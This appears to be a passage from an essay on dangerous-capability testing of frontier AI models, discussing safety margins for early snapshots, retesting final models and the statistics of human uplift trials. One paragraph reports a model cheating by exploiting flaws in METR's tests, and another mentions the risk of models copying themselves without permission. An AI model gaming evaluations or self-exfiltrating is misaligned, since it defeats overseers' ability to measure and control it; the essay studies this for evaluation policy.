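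The largest past gain is only a good guide if the developer has seen many. If the next model's gain is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of past gains, the chance that it will be the largest yet is

1/(n + 1)

where n is the number of past gains. With three past models, the next gain will exceed the margin a quarter of the time. Getting that chance down to 5% takes 19 models. Even this is optimistic if developers keep doing more late training, because newer models would then tend to gain more than older ones did.

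Outsiders have almost no evidence on this question. Public documents from Anthropic and OpenAI allow only two reasonably direct estimates on tests related to dangerous capabilities: o1 rose on software repairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell on the robot task. These estimates concern different skills, and neither covers biology. Open models such as Olmo 3 offer more data, but only on ordinary skills.

Developers are better placed to set these margins. Anthropic could use its unpublished snapshot scores to calculate past gains on each test and set a separate margin for each area. It could then publish the margins without the scores.

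### Retesting the final model

With retesting, developers don't have to guess what later training added. Retesting is usually the better choice for automated tests, since developers can rerun them on a helpful-only version of the final model.

Repeating the Opus 4.5 human trial would take four days of each expert's time, plus recruitment and grading. Outside testers are also short of capacity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may publish measurements some time after a model's release, or skip some models altogether.

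A developer can save money by reusing the control group. Its members never had the model, so their scores remain valid if the task, time limit and grading stay the same, and only the group working with the final version has to be newly recruited. But a repeat would not have shown whether Opus 4.5 was above or below the uplift line. If ten people took part and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points (invented figures), the group's average would have a standard error of nearly 5 points, far more than the 1 point in question. When a result is that close, it is sensible to treat the line as crossed.

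Retesting also doesn't help if the test no longer works. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the final checkpoint and to a version it calls "railfree". It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. Counting those attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it relied partly on other test results and the general trend in AI progress.

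A margin can work well when a model is far from the danger threshold and someone checks it later. After evaluating GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves without permission. That conclusion covered only incremental changes, and METR later checked whether a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, stayed within that limit. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and found no important changes in how OpenAI had built or trained it. This margin was between models, but the same reasoning applies to snapshots.

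A developer could therefore run human trials on an early snapshot, rerun the automated tests on the final model, and repeat the human trials only if the snapshot's result plus the margin reaches the threshold. While it waits for the repeat, it can release the model with the stronger safeguards or delay the release. If it keeps the weights private, it can also tighten its filters after release in response to a bad result from a later test. A developer that publishes the weights can't take them back, so it has much more reason to test the exact version it will release.
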